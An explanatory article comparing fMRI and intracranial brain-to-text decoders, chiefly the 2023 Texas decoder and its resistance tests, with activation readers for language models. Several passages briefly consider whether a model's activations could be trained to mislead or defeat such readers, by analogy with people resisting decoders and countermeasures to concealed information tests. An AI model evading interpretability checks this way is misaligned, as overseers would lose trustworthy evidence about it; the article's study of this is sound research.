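# What decoding text from human brains teaches about reading language model activations

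## Reading text out of a brain or a model: the basic ideas

A brain decoder turns recordings of a person's brain activity into text. Researchers build them to give people who have lost their speech a way to communicate, and to study how the brain represents language. The field has grown quickly. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists 920 papers and datasets going back to 2008, 511 of them from 2024 or later.

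A similar tool now exists for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An activation reader turns these numbers into a written statement. People who check models for safety would like a second source of evidence because a model's answers may not reveal everything that influenced them.

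Experiments on people seem a natural source of lessons for reading model activations, because volunteers can report afterwards what they heard or thought, and can try to defeat the decoder on request. Hardly anyone has tested whether these lessons carry over. A claim like "brain decoders fail in this way, so activation readers will too" is usually an inference by analogy. The analogy has an obvious weakness, because researchers can record a model's activations completely, without noise, and replay them at will, none of which they can do with a brain. Researchers borrowed from neuroscience before these tools existed. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of representational similarity analysis, a way of comparing patterns of activity that neuroscientists published in 2008 for human brain recordings and that Mehrer and colleagues applied to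 artificial networks in 2020. A 2024 proposal for "multilevel interpretability" argued for such borrowing more generally, because neuroscientists had already met many of the same difficulties.

### What a brain recording contains

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the firing of neurons only indirectly. When neurons in a patch of brain are more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood. The scanner detects this change because blood's magnetic properties depend on how much oxygen it carries. It divides the brain into small volumes called voxels and returns one number per voxel per scan. The best-known fMRI text decoder, which a team in Texas published in 2023, used voxels 2.6 millimetres on a side and one scan every two seconds, according to Yang and colleagues.

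The two-second figure is only the interval between scans. The blood response to a brief burst of neural activity takes roughly ten seconds to rise and fall. A speaker says twenty words or more in that time, so each scan mixes responses to many words, and the response to any one word is spread over several scans. The spatial resolution is also coarse. Keller and Eisenmann put a typical voxel at 27 cubic millimetres, with a signal that averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. But fMRI can cover much of the brain at once, without surgery.

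Implanted electrodes have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Surgeons place them on the surface of the brain or in the tissue itself, where they pick up electrical activity directly. This is called intracranial recording. One 2025 speech system in the survey by Yang and colleagues used 256 microelectrodes in a region of cortex involved in speech movements. The equipment sampled voltages 30,000 times a second, and the software summarised the firing in 10-millisecond bins, so it produced 200 bins in the time the Texas setup took for one scan. That is fast enough to follow individual speech sounds. But the electrodes require surgery and cover very little of the brain, and software cannot recover activity from tissue they do not sample.

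The choice of recording therefore limits what kind of text a decoder can aim for. Fast signals from speech-movement areas can support a word-for-word transcript of what a person is trying to say. Slow signals from across the brain suit something closer to the gist of a passage. (The most common method in the survey is actually EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp. It is fast and needs no surgery, but each sensor picks up a mixture of activity from many sources.)

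### What a model's activations are

A language model first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

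An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) works with activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, one token position at a time. In a model of that size, each list has a few thousand numbers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced one activation reader in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). That paper compares activations to neural activity in the human brain and adds that both are hard to understand.

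Recording from a model is much easier than recording from a brain, though. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, listed the advantages of his job over a neuroscientist's in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He can record every neuron in a network, without noise, while it processes millions of inputs. If he recorded the wrong thing the first time, he can go back to the same neurons, which have not changed. He also has the strength of every connection, and can switch off a neuron or set it to a chosen value to see what happens. Colleagues elsewhere can study the identical network, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to an interesting neuron because probes have to come out, animals die and volunteers leave. These advantages depend on having the model's internal parameters, so someone who can reach a commercial model only through a chat window cannot record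 anything.

Complete access to a model's activations is not enough to understand them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that the raw numbers are opaque to a human reader. Still, the difference in access between brains and models affects which results from brain decoding are likely to transfer. If a brain decoder fails because the scan was too blurred or the volunteer moved, the failure probably has no counterpart in a model. If it fails because its own language model supplied plausible words that the recording did not support, a perfect recording would remove only part of the problem, and activation readers could well have the same fault.

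### Probes, decoders and encoding models

The simplest activation reader is a linear probe, which answers a single question about an activation. Write $h$ for the activation. The probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$ and $b$ is a constant. If the score is above zero the probe outputs one label, say "true", and otherwise the other. To train it, researchers collect activations for examples whose labels they already know, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the scores separate the two groups. They then test it on examples that played no part in the training.

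Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler ran true and false statements through language models and trained a classifier of this type on the activations. With some preprocessing, it labelled 94% of test statements correctly using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The statements were all unambiguous, which presumably helped. Neuroscientists had used the same procedure, called multi-voxel pattern analysis, for years. Their classifiers use voxel readings instead of model activations, and labels such as "face" and "house" instead of "true" and "false", but very little else differs. Keller and Eisenmann call the two methods essentially equivalent.

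They also share a weakness, which is that a correct label does not show what the classifier detected. The philosophical paper *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) discusses an example from the neuroscientists Kay and Naselaris, in which a decoder can tell from someone's brain activity whether they are watching an action film or a romantic comedy. The decoder's success does not show that the brain region represents film genres, since action films may simply contain more visual energy. By the same reasoning, though this is an inference, a truth probe might track something that merely tends to accompany truth in the test sentences, such as how familiar they are.

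Other readers produce free text instead of a fixed label. *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (2025) presents CorText, a system that feeds brain data into the internal space of a language model so that a researcher can ask questions about the scan in ordinary language. Its closest counterparts for models are activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. An NLA pairs a model that describes an activation with one that reconstructs the activation from the description.

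All the methods so far are forms of decoding, which goes from a recording to a label or to words. An encoding model does the reverse and predicts brain activity from text. Researchers usually pass the text a volunteer heard through a language model, take the resulting activations $x$, and fit weights $w_v$ for each voxel $v$ so that the prediction $\hat{y}_v = w_v \cdot x$ is close to the measured response. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) treats it as established that such predictions work for fMRI voxels, sensors outside the head and intracranial recordings.

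Language models and brains already have a measurable connection, because model activations help to predict brain recordings. But natural speech has strong regularities in its timing and vocabulary, and model activations have enough dimensions to fit them. Without strict controls, as *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) argues, a good prediction score is therefore weak evidence that a model shares the organisation of the brain's language system.

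Encoding models matter for decoding because a decoder can search with one. It generates many candidate sentences, predicts the brain response to each, and keeps those whose predictions best match the recording; the Texas decoder works roughly like this. Bayes' rule gives the logic:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{recording}) \propto P(\text{recording} \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{text}).$$

The encoding model supplies the first factor on the right. The second is the language prior, which is the probability the decoder's own language model assigns to the text without using the recording. When the recording carries little information, the first factor is about the same for every candidate, so the prior determines most of the output, which can still be fluent English.

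### What counts as reading a mind

Rathkopf and colleagues define neuroscientific mind reading as discerning mental content from a prediction about some property of the experiment, such as which picture the subject saw. During testing, the prediction must not use symbols that the subject produces on purpose, and the algorithm that computes it may take only neural data as input. Researchers may still use words and labels during training.

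The restriction on symbols excludes codes as well as speech. For example, a paralysed patient might agree with a doctor to count backwards from 100 for "yes", which raises activity in a language area, and to picture a placid lake for "no". The doctor reads the answer from the brain, but this is communication because the patient is using a code. The definition would also exclude a device that picks up commands to the speech muscles, if those commands are under the subject's deliberate control. That seems to rule out most decoders of attempted speech, since their users are trying to speak. However, software that determines from a scan whether someone is looking at a face or a house does qualify. Mind reading in this sense has existed for about twenty years, and it is more useful to ask how good a given case of it is.

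They offer four measures for that. They leave out accuracy because accuracy scores are comparable only within one experimental design. For example, 90% correct with two options is much easier to achieve than 90% with a thousand.

Granularity is how fine a decoder's distinctions are. A decoder that can identify which of 1,000 photographs a person saw has finer granularity than one that can do this for only 500. Granularity always has a limit, because people can always add more detail to a thought. For example, a decoder that only separates "chair" from "table" will miss the thought that this is a Barcelona chair by Mies van der Rohe.

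Generalizability is the distance between the training data and the test data, which may involve new words, new kinds of picture, or new people. In a 2017 study that the paper describes, van den Hurk and colleagues trained a decoder on blind participants and used it to identify sound categories, only four in all, from the brain activity of sighted participants. Rathkopf and colleagues see a trade-off here, because a decoder that has to cope with differences between brains works with a noisier signal and can make fewer distinctions.

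Independence from the stimulus is the degree to which the decoded content comes from the subject rather than from what the experimenter has just presented. Decoding a wandering mind would score very high, but nobody would have a right answer to compare with the output. Rissman and colleagues partly solved this problem in 2016. Their participants wore cameras for three weeks and later looked at photographs in a scanner, some from their own camera and some from other people's. The decoder told the two kinds apart almost perfectly, so it depended on memory, and the experimenters could still check every answer. Models pose the same problem. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can directly check a description of an activation, because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

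Independence from background knowledge is the degree to which a decoder's answer comes from the subject rather than from information the decoder already had. A psychic who asks "who is X?", where X is a very common local name, will often seem to have read the client's mind. Decoders can benefit from background knowledge too. One system from 2016 used brain activity to label film clips with a vocabulary of 1,705 terms, and it relied on a lexical database for the relations between terms, for instance that a station wagon is a kind of car. The database contains fairly little information about what is in a particular clip. If the designers had also given the system a list of the cars in the films with their colours, a correct answer of "blue car" would depend very little on the brain activity.

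### Four questions for any reader

These measures are older than current text decoders, and they leave out some of what matters when the subject might be a stranger, an opponent or a machine. Four questions, which partly overlap with these measures, apply to both brain decoders and activation readers.

- What data from the subject did the reader need? Rathkopf and colleagues do not count training data as background knowledge, so a decoder loses nothing on their measures if it needs many hours of recordings from each person. In practice this can decide whether anyone can use it at all. For a model, collecting more activations costs only computing time.
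- Does it work on a new subject? No two people have the same neurons. Models differ here, because exact copies of a model have exactly the same activations for the same input (up to rounding), and a reader for one copy will serve for all of them. The difficulty starts when developers train the model further, or when the subject is a different model altogether.
- Does it work on an unwilling subject? The philosophical paper mostly sets this aside, on the grounds that participation in experiments is voluntary and the equipment too cumbersome for covert use. Neither ground applies to a model, whose developer can record it without any cooperation. The open issue for models is whether training could produce activations that mislead a reader, or that it cannot interpret.
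- How much of the text comes from the reader itself? One way to find out is a blind control, in which researchers give the decoder blank or mismatched recordings and score its output as usual. The same test is possible with an activation reader, using activations from some unrelated text. If the score barely drops, the subject contributed very little to the words.

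## The Texas fMRI decoder: how it produces text

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder, developed in a laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, that turns a person's fMRI scans into running text. Earlier non-invasive decoders could typically produce only single words or short phrases, as Freeman (2023) notes in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*. The Texas decoder can produce text for a whole story, but its output is a loose paraphrase, good in some places and badly wrong in others.

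The decoder searches for text that fits the scan rather than translating the scan directly into words. A language model proposes candidates, and the decoder uses an encoding model to select among them. Every word in the output therefore comes from the language model, and the brain data only affects which candidates are selected.

### Training on 16 hours of stories

Three participants each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in the scanner. The stories came from *The Moth Radio Hour* and *Modern Love*, five or six to a session, according to *Reporting Summary* (Huth, 2023), a methods checklist published with the paper. The participants were probably close to ideal subjects, since they were all lab members who had volunteered, and they wore custom-made head cases to keep still.

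Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, rebuilt the pipeline and set out its steps. The software runs the transcript of each story through GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, and takes the activations at layer 9 for each word, with five words of context. Call the resulting numbers $x(t)$ for the words around scan $t$. Blood responds slowly, so the predicted response of voxel $v$ adds up contributions from several earlier scans:

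$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_{v,d} \cdot x(t-d).$$

Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *BrainLLM*, follow the Texas team in using a window of four scans, or eight seconds. To find the weights, the software minimises

$$\sum_t \big(y_v(t) - \hat{y}_v(t)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_d \lVert w_{v,d} \rVert^2,$$

where $y_v(t)$ is the measured response. The second term penalises large weights, a technique known as ridge regression. It matters because the data are thinner than they sound. Sixteen hours at one scan every two seconds is about 28,800 scans, while GPT-1 produces 768 numbers per word, so with four delays every voxel has more than 3,000 weights. Without the penalty, the model would fit a lot of noise.

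A scan has around 100,000 voxels, and most of them have little to do with the meaning of stories. The pipeline keeps the 10,000 whose responses it can predict best.

Training on more data from the same person improves decoding, but with diminishing returns. Tang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained on 3, 7, 11 and 15 sessions. They worried that it might be an artefact because the larger training sets contained the smaller ones, but the curve had almost the same shape in a simulation with separate sets. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) compares collecting more data per person with adding more people, using 13.5 hours from each of eight participants. At that scale, more data per person improved decoding more than additional people did. This fits the Texas design, in which each encoding model works only for the person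 whose data trained it.

### From new scans to text

Decoding begins with new scans from the same person and runs in a loop:

1. The software estimates from the scans when the person heard new words. Otherwise it would not know how much text to write.
2. The language model proposes possible next words for each candidate text so far.
3. The encoding model predicts the brain response to each extended candidate, and the software compares the prediction with the scan.
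4. The software keeps the best candidates, discards the rest and returns to the first step.

This is a beam search, and the "beam" is the set of surviving candidates. According to the supplement to Ye and colleagues' paper, the Texas beam holds 200 candidates, and each can receive at most five continuations, so the encoding model scores up to 1,000 texts at every step. Keeping so many candidates is useful because fMRI blurs the evidence for a word over the next several seconds and mixes it with the response to neighbouring words. A decoder that kept only its best guess at each step would often have to choose before most of the evidence had arrived.

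*fMRI2GES* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reuses the method with GPT-2. To shortlist next words, it ranks all possible words by probability and keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. That group may contain little besides "license" after "I don't have my driver's", but it could contain dozens of verbs after "she", so a cap on the number of continuations is also useful.

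The language model's training data also affects the decoded text. Ye and colleagues report that the Texas team used a private model trained on stories from Reddit, which are close in style to the radio stories in the experiment. About 100 seconds into one story, the output for the second participant includes "i know this will get buried", a stock phrase from Reddit posts that matches nothing the participant heard. The output also leaves out numbers, as in "after about minutes of this", presumably because the decoder's vocabulary has no digits.

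### An invented example of the scoring

The following example uses invented numbers to show the trade-off between the scan and the language prior. Suppose a scan has only three voxels, with a measured response $r = (1.0, -0.5, 0.2)$, and there are two candidate texts.

- Candidate A is a fairly unlikely sentence, with prior probability 0.02. The encoding model predicts the response (0.8, −0.4, 0.1).
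- Candidate B is five times as likely, with prior probability 0.10. Its predicted response is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3).

If the noise is Gaussian, independent across voxels and equally large in all of them, taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{text}) - \frac{\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

leaving out terms that are the same for every candidate. Here $\hat{r}$ is the predicted response and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The squared error for A is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. For B it is 0.81 + 1.21 + 0.01 = 2.03.

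| Candidate | Log prior | Squared error | Score at variance 0.25 | Score at variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.91 | 0.06 | **−4.03** | −3.94 |
| B | −2.30 | 2.03 | −6.36 | **−3.32** |

With little noise, A wins easily because it fits the scan. At the higher noise level, B wins, even though the measured response is the same and B predicts the wrong sign for the second voxel. The switch happens at a variance of about 0.61. Above that, B's mismatch with the scan is no longer strong enough evidence to outweigh a prior five times as large as A's.

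The real pipeline estimates the noise from data instead of assuming one variance for every voxel. More importantly, it applies the prior mainly through the language model's shortlist. Once words are on the shortlist, the choice between them depends mostly on how well each fits the scan, so A would beat B at either noise level if both were on it. If A was too improbable to make the shortlist, B would win however clear the scan was.

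When the signal is weak, the language model still determines the text, but in a different way. If noise swamps the brain response, the fit to the scan selects more or less at random from the continuations the language model rates most likely.

### Heard stories

The main test used stories that were not in the training data. One was "Where There's Smoke" by Jenifer Hixson, a roughly ten-minute story about a young woman who jumps out of her boyfriend's car at night and meets a stranger while looking for a light for her cigarette. Ye and colleagues report the decoder's scores on this story alongside scores for text that the same language model wrote without brain data.

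| Input | BLEU-1 | METEOR | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brain data | 0.191 | 0.132 | 96.4% |
| Participant 1 | 0.233 | 0.162 | 94.1% |
| Participant 2 | 0.243 | 0.168 | 93.5% |
| Participant 3 | 0.247 | 0.170 | 92.4% |

BLEU-1 is roughly the share of output words that also occur in the true text. METEOR is similar but gives some credit for synonyms and related word forms. Word error rate is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the true text, so lower is better. By word error rate, the decoder is useless as a transcriber, improving on text written without a scan by only two to four percentage points. Most of the BLEU score also comes from the language model, because casual English stories share many common words.

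The decoder scores better on measures of meaning. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* reports that it captured the meaning better than chance at 72 to 82% of time points. UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* reports that about half the time, the text closely, and sometimes precisely, matched the intended meaning. The two figures are compatible because a close match is a much stricter standard than beating chance. The university doesn't say how it arrived at "half", so the figure is best taken as a rough description.

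The most quoted example comes from about five minutes into "Where There's Smoke". The speaker says "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produces "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The paraphrase is striking, but it comes from only one of three participants. Tang and colleagues published the full output for all three. At the same point, the text for participant 1 is about getting a licence so that the narrator's mother could have the narrator out of the house. In the text for participant 2, the narrator needs a cab and decides to call a friend for a lift. The team fitted each decoder separately, and all three outputs matched the topic, which is decent evidence that the topic came from the brain. Only one output came close to the speaker's statement, and it replaced "I" with "she". Pronouns are a known weakness of the system, and it cannot decode names.

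According to Huth, the team developed its analysis using participant 3's scans for one test story, then froze the method before viewing any other results. The other two participants' scores are therefore a less biased test of the method, and they are only slightly lower.

The full output shows what "gist" means here. The word "cigarette" occurs more than a dozen times in the actual story but never in the decoded text for any participant. But near the end, when the narrator reflects on how disgusting and yet comforting smoking is, the text for participant 1 mentions alcohol being addictive and then "a wonderful drug", and the text for participant 3 mentions someone getting "addicted to that stuff". The decoder seems to have produced the wrong item from the right category. The decoded text often captures the social situation better. When the stranger first appears, crying, all three outputs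 describe a woman in visible distress.

Huth, quoted by Freeman, attributes the paraphrasing to each scan mixing many words together, which lets the decoder recover the overall idea but not the exact words. The choice of features probably contributes too. The encoding model uses GPT-1 activations, which tend to be similar for words with related meanings, so the model may predict responses to "cigarette" and "alcohol" that are too similar to tell apart in a noisy scan.

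The meaning was also available from more than one part of the brain. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports that the team tested the decoder on signals from only one of three language-related regions at a time. By most measures it still did much better than chance, and with signals from a region in the prefrontal cortex it could reproduce most of the word sequences decoded from the whole brain. A decoder of this kind may therefore not need signals from the whole brain. It may not need fMRI's full resolution either. When the researchers blurred their scans to imitate a cheaper optical method worn on the head, the decoder lost some of its performance but not all.

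### Imagined stories and silent films

In another test, participants silently told themselves one-minute passages from five stories. The encoding models were the same as before, trained only on heard speech. Accuracy dropped, but the researchers could still tell from the output which of the five stories a participant was imagining. This is a coarse test, since a random guess would be right one time in five.

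Some of the matches are close. In one passage, a boy whispers to a girl on a rooftop that she is the bravest girl he knows, and the text for participant 2 includes "hugs me tight and whispers you saved me". In another, a father stops at a diner and orders his son a meal. The text for participant 3 mentions driving to a restaurant in the middle of nowhere and ordering a beer, but the text for participant 1 tells a story about a wife and a bank account. Anyone who looks through this much text will find a few matches, so the identification of the right story is much better evidence than these examples.

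The participants also watched four short films without sound. The team compared the decoder's output with the films' audio descriptions for blind viewers and found more similarity than chance would produce. According to Scientific American, this surprised Huth more than the imagined stories did. At a press briefing he said he thought the team was decoding "something that is deeper than language". Because the films were silent, the result makes it hard to argue that the decoder depends on the sound of speech.

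But the similarity is faint. One film, *La Luna*, is about a boy who sweeps fallen stars off the moon with his father and grandfather. At about the point where a star crash-lands, the text for participant 2 reads "i hear a crash and see a cloud of dust". Much of the rest has no visible connection to the film. It includes a brother's suicide, several hospital visits and a knife wound, which look more like Reddit stories. The university's claim that the decoder accurately described "certain events" is fair, but a reader who hadn't seen the film couldn't tell which ones.

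### The 2026 replication and newer decoders

Suvakovic and colleagues tested their rebuilt pipeline on participant 3's scans, using three stories held out of training, none of which was "Where There's Smoke." With the original settings, they got an average METEOR of 0.134 and BLEU-1 of 0.181, below the 2023 scores. They then tried two changes.

| Version | METEOR | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 voxels, GPT-1 proposes words | 0.134 | 0.181 |
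| 15,000 voxels, GPT-1 proposes words | 0.140 | 0.185 |
| 15,000 voxels, GPT-2 medium proposes words | 0.144 | 0.195 |
| Best version chosen separately for each story | 0.149 | 0.200 |

The paper's main result is an 11% gain in METEOR, from 0.134 to 0.149. This slightly overstates the improvement because it uses the best version for each story, chosen after seeing the scores. Using one version throughout gives a gain of about 7%. GPT-2 medium has three times as many parameters as GPT-1, but it lowered the METEOR score on one of the three stories.

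It is also hard to tell how much of the replication's score came from the brain data. On "Where There's Smoke", text written without a scan got a METEOR of 0.132, almost the same as the replication's starting point. A no-scan score for the replication's own three stories would be the right comparison, and it could be lower, but the results table does not include one.

The word error rate points to a separate problem. It averages about 119% in the replication, and an error rate can exceed 100% only if the output contains many extra words. The rebuilt decoder was probably overestimating how many words the participant had heard, a fault that the 2023 scores do not show. (The same paper tests an unrelated decoder built on Llama, a newer language model, whose scores barely moved when it received blank scans.)

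The method also seems to work less well with little training data. In *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained on about two and a half hours of Chinese stories per person. Their Texas-style linear baseline scored lower on BLEU than text produced without brain data for three of the six participants in their results table. Their system, which replaces the linear model with a neural network, scored higher than the text produced without brain data for all six. The language and software also differed from the original, so the shortage of data is only one possible cause of the baseline's low scores.

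Several newer decoders outperform the 2023 Texas decoder. Ye and colleagues' decoder feeds the brain data into the language model as it generates text, instead of using the data afterwards to choose among candidates. On the story "Where There's Smoke", it scored 0.20 to 0.22 on METEOR, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the Texas decoder, though their BLEU-1 scores were about the same.

The broadest comparison is *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). They ran the 2023 method and their own SemDecoder on brain recordings of people listening to English, Chinese and French, and compared both with text generated without brain data. SemDecoder scored highest on every metric in every dataset.

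## People who resisted the decoder

The scores so far come from participants who cooperated by lying still and listening. The Texas team also asked the same three people to resist the decoder. Each heard parts of a story in the scanner while silently doing a different mental task, and the researchers ran the scans through the decoder already trained on that person. They checked how well the output matched the story, using ordinary listening as the baseline.

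In the 2023 paper, three participants tried to resist the decoder in three ways while listening to a story: counting by sevens, naming and imagining animals, and telling themselves a different story. In all three participants, naming animals and telling a different story each made the decoded text match the heard story significantly less well than it did during ordinary listening. Limiting the decoder to a particular brain region did not prevent this.

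Published accounts differ on whether counting disrupted the decoder. BBC Science Focus' *This machine can read your mind* includes it among the tasks that did, and Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* mentions maths problems. NIH, UT Austin News and Freeman name only the animal and story tasks. The paper supports the shorter list, because it reports a significant drop in decoding for those two tasks but not for counting. The two magazines may have mistaken the tasks the team tried for the tasks that worked. Counting might still have a modest effect, which a test this small could easily miss, but the experiment is not evidence that it protects anyone.

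It is less clear how thoroughly the two successful tasks defeated the decoder. Huth told Scientific American that when people told themselves another story, the decoder "just kind of fell apart entirely", and the university's account uses the word "completely". A significant drop in score doesn't establish either description, because the baseline was already a loose paraphrase, and the decoder can score well below it and still recover some information about the story.

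### Refusing, ignoring and drowning out

A person can fail to cooperate with a decoder in at least three ways, and the evidence for each comes from a different experiment.

The first way to resist the decoder is to refuse to supply training data. *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, a 2022 conference abstract by Tang, LeBel and colleagues, reports that decoders trained on other people's scans did substantially worse than decoders trained on the person's own. The researchers took this to suggest that training needs the subject's cooperation. Huth told the university's news service that a person has to spend the hours in the scanner "being perfectly still, and paying good attention" to the stories. Someone who only pretended to cooperate could presumably spoil the data by daydreaming. Moving would also work, since fMRI is highly sensitive to motion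 (PsyPost, 2023).

Refusing to provide training scans protects people only if a decoder can't be trained on other people's data instead. Researchers have since transferred semantic decoders between people using responses to silent films, according to *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*. Refusing also doesn't help people who have already supplied their scans, as the three participants in the resistance test had.

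People can also resist the decoder by not attending to the words they hear. The team tested this with a recording of more than one person speaking at once. Participants heard it several times and followed a different speaker each time. The decoder reconstructed the speech of whichever speaker they were following. The comparison is well controlled because the sound was the same each time and only the listener's attention changed.

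Finally, a person can think about something else, as the animal and story tasks required. This overlaps with not attending, since anyone absorbed in a story of their own is also ignoring the one in the headphones. The resistance test therefore can't show how much of the drop came from the brain responding less to the heard story and how much came from the new thoughts masking that response.

### Why an ignored story leaves little to decode

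The parts of the brain that process sound still respond to a voice that the listener ignores. But the Texas decoder relies mostly on voxels that respond to meaning, and these probably respond only weakly to a story that the listener is not following.

A simple model shows what this does to the search for matching text. Suppose the measured response is

$$r = \alpha s + \beta m + \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ is the response that the encoding model predicts for the heard story, $m$ is the one it predicts for the person's own thoughts, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stand for how fully the person processes each of them for meaning. Now compare the true story with some unrelated text whose predicted response is $u$. If $s$, $m$ and $u$ are equally large and uncorrelated, the true story fits the scan better by

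$$\lVert r-u\rVert^2 - \lVert r-s\rVert^2 = 2\alpha\lVert s\rVert^2 + \text{noise}.$$

When a person ignores the story, $\alpha$ is small. The true text then has almost no advantage over an unrelated one, and most of the wording comes from the language model.

By the same calculation, the person's own thoughts have an advantage of $2\beta\lVert m\rVert^2$ over unrelated text. Once $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, a description of those thoughts fits the scan better than the story in the headphones. So thinking about something else doesn't disable the decoder, which may pick up those thoughts instead. In the earlier imagined-speech test, the decoder's output revealed which of five stories participants were telling themselves. Someone who resists by telling a different story could therefore reveal that story, though this matters little if it is harmless. Huth described the output as gibberish,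 which suggests that the decoder did not recover the substitute story cleanly either, perhaps because it was fitting a mixture of the two.

The model also suggests why counting might be a poor defence, although this is speculation. A string of numbers has very little of the narrative meaning that the encoding model learned to predict, so $\beta$ would be small. If counting also left participants enough attention to follow some of the story, $\alpha$ would stay fairly high. However, some decoders can detect counting. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports that software reading from electrodes in the motor cortex picked up silent counting that nobody had told the participants to do.

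### How far the resistance result goes

Three participants is a small number, though the effect appeared in each of them. They were also unusual because they came from the lab itself, and Huth was one of them, according to Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)*. People who know how a decoder works should be better than most at confusing it. A stranger with no instructions might well try counting. But the experimenters chose the participants' tasks, and someone free to experiment might find a better one.

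More importantly, the volunteers were only pretending to be unwilling. They had nothing to lose, and they only had to keep up each task for part of a story. A prisoner would have to keep naming animals for as long as the scanner ran, probably while frightened and tired, and an interrogator could interrupt with questions. A prisoner could also keep moving their head, which the volunteers had no reason to do. It is hard to guess whether real resistance would be more or less effective than pretended resistance.

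The team had trained the decoder on scans of attentive listeners and did not retrain it on scans of people who were resisting. A determined opponent would retrain it, and would already have the training labels, because whoever plays the story knows every word of it. In principle, a retrained encoding model could learn the fainter responses that an ignored story leaves behind. It could also learn the responses that naming animals produces and subtract them. Neither would help if an ignored story leaves no usable trace in the scan, and the 2023 test does not show whether it does. Retraining would be much easier with a language model, because its developer can always collect more activations. By analogy, showing that a model can defeat one fixed reader would be weak evidence that it could defeat the next one.

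The last limit is that the participants were trying to hide a story that was being played to them. By the measures of Rathkopf and colleagues, this is decoding with little independence from the stimulus. A secret is different, because nothing in the scanner has to bring it to mind. That may make it easier to hide from a decoder that follows a running train of thought, since a person can think about something else. But an interrogator who wants to know whether a suspect recognises a face doesn't need running text. They can show the face and look for signs of recognition, and recognising a familiar face is much harder to avoid than following a story.

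### Hiding what one knows

Researchers were studying this problem well before the Texas decoder existed. In a concealed information test, the examiner shows a person a series of items. One of them, called the probe, means something only to a person with the relevant knowledge, such as the weapon used in a crime. The others are irrelevant items of the same type. Someone who recognises the probe tends to respond to it more strongly, even while denying any knowledge of it. The test therefore depends on a difference:

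$$D = R_{\text{probe}} - \overline{R}_{\text{irrelevant}},$$

where $R_{\text{probe}}$ is the response to the probe and $\overline{R}_{\text{irrelevant}}$ is the average response to the other items.

Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2010) ran a test of this type with fMRI in *Lying in the Scanner*. Volunteers saw a series of dates that included their own birthday, and denied that the birthday meant anything to them. The researchers detected the deception in individual participants with 100% accuracy from activity in two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Participants then used countermeasures they had practised. When certain irrelevant dates appeared, they made movements too slight for anyone to notice, such as moving a finger or toe. Accuracy fell to 33%, and the group-level difference between deceptive and honest responses was no longer robust.

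The volunteers gave some of the irrelevant dates a private significance, which probably raised the response to those dates and shrank $D$, so they did not have to suppress their recognition of the birthday. The participants in the Texas test instead reduced or covered up the signal itself. This difference helps explain why a trick can work against one reader and not another. Honts and colleagues found in 1996 that counting backwards by sevens at the irrelevant items was an effective countermeasure to a concealed information test. Mental effort that doesn't resemble a story is enough to disturb a measure of how much an item stands out.

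The fall from 100% to 33% is a strong reason not to judge any brain-reading method by its accuracy on people who aren't trying to beat it. It doesn't estimate how much accuracy text decoders would lose, because the fMRI test answered one yes-or-no question from the level of activity in a couple of regions, and that is easier to imitate than a pattern spread over thousands of voxels.

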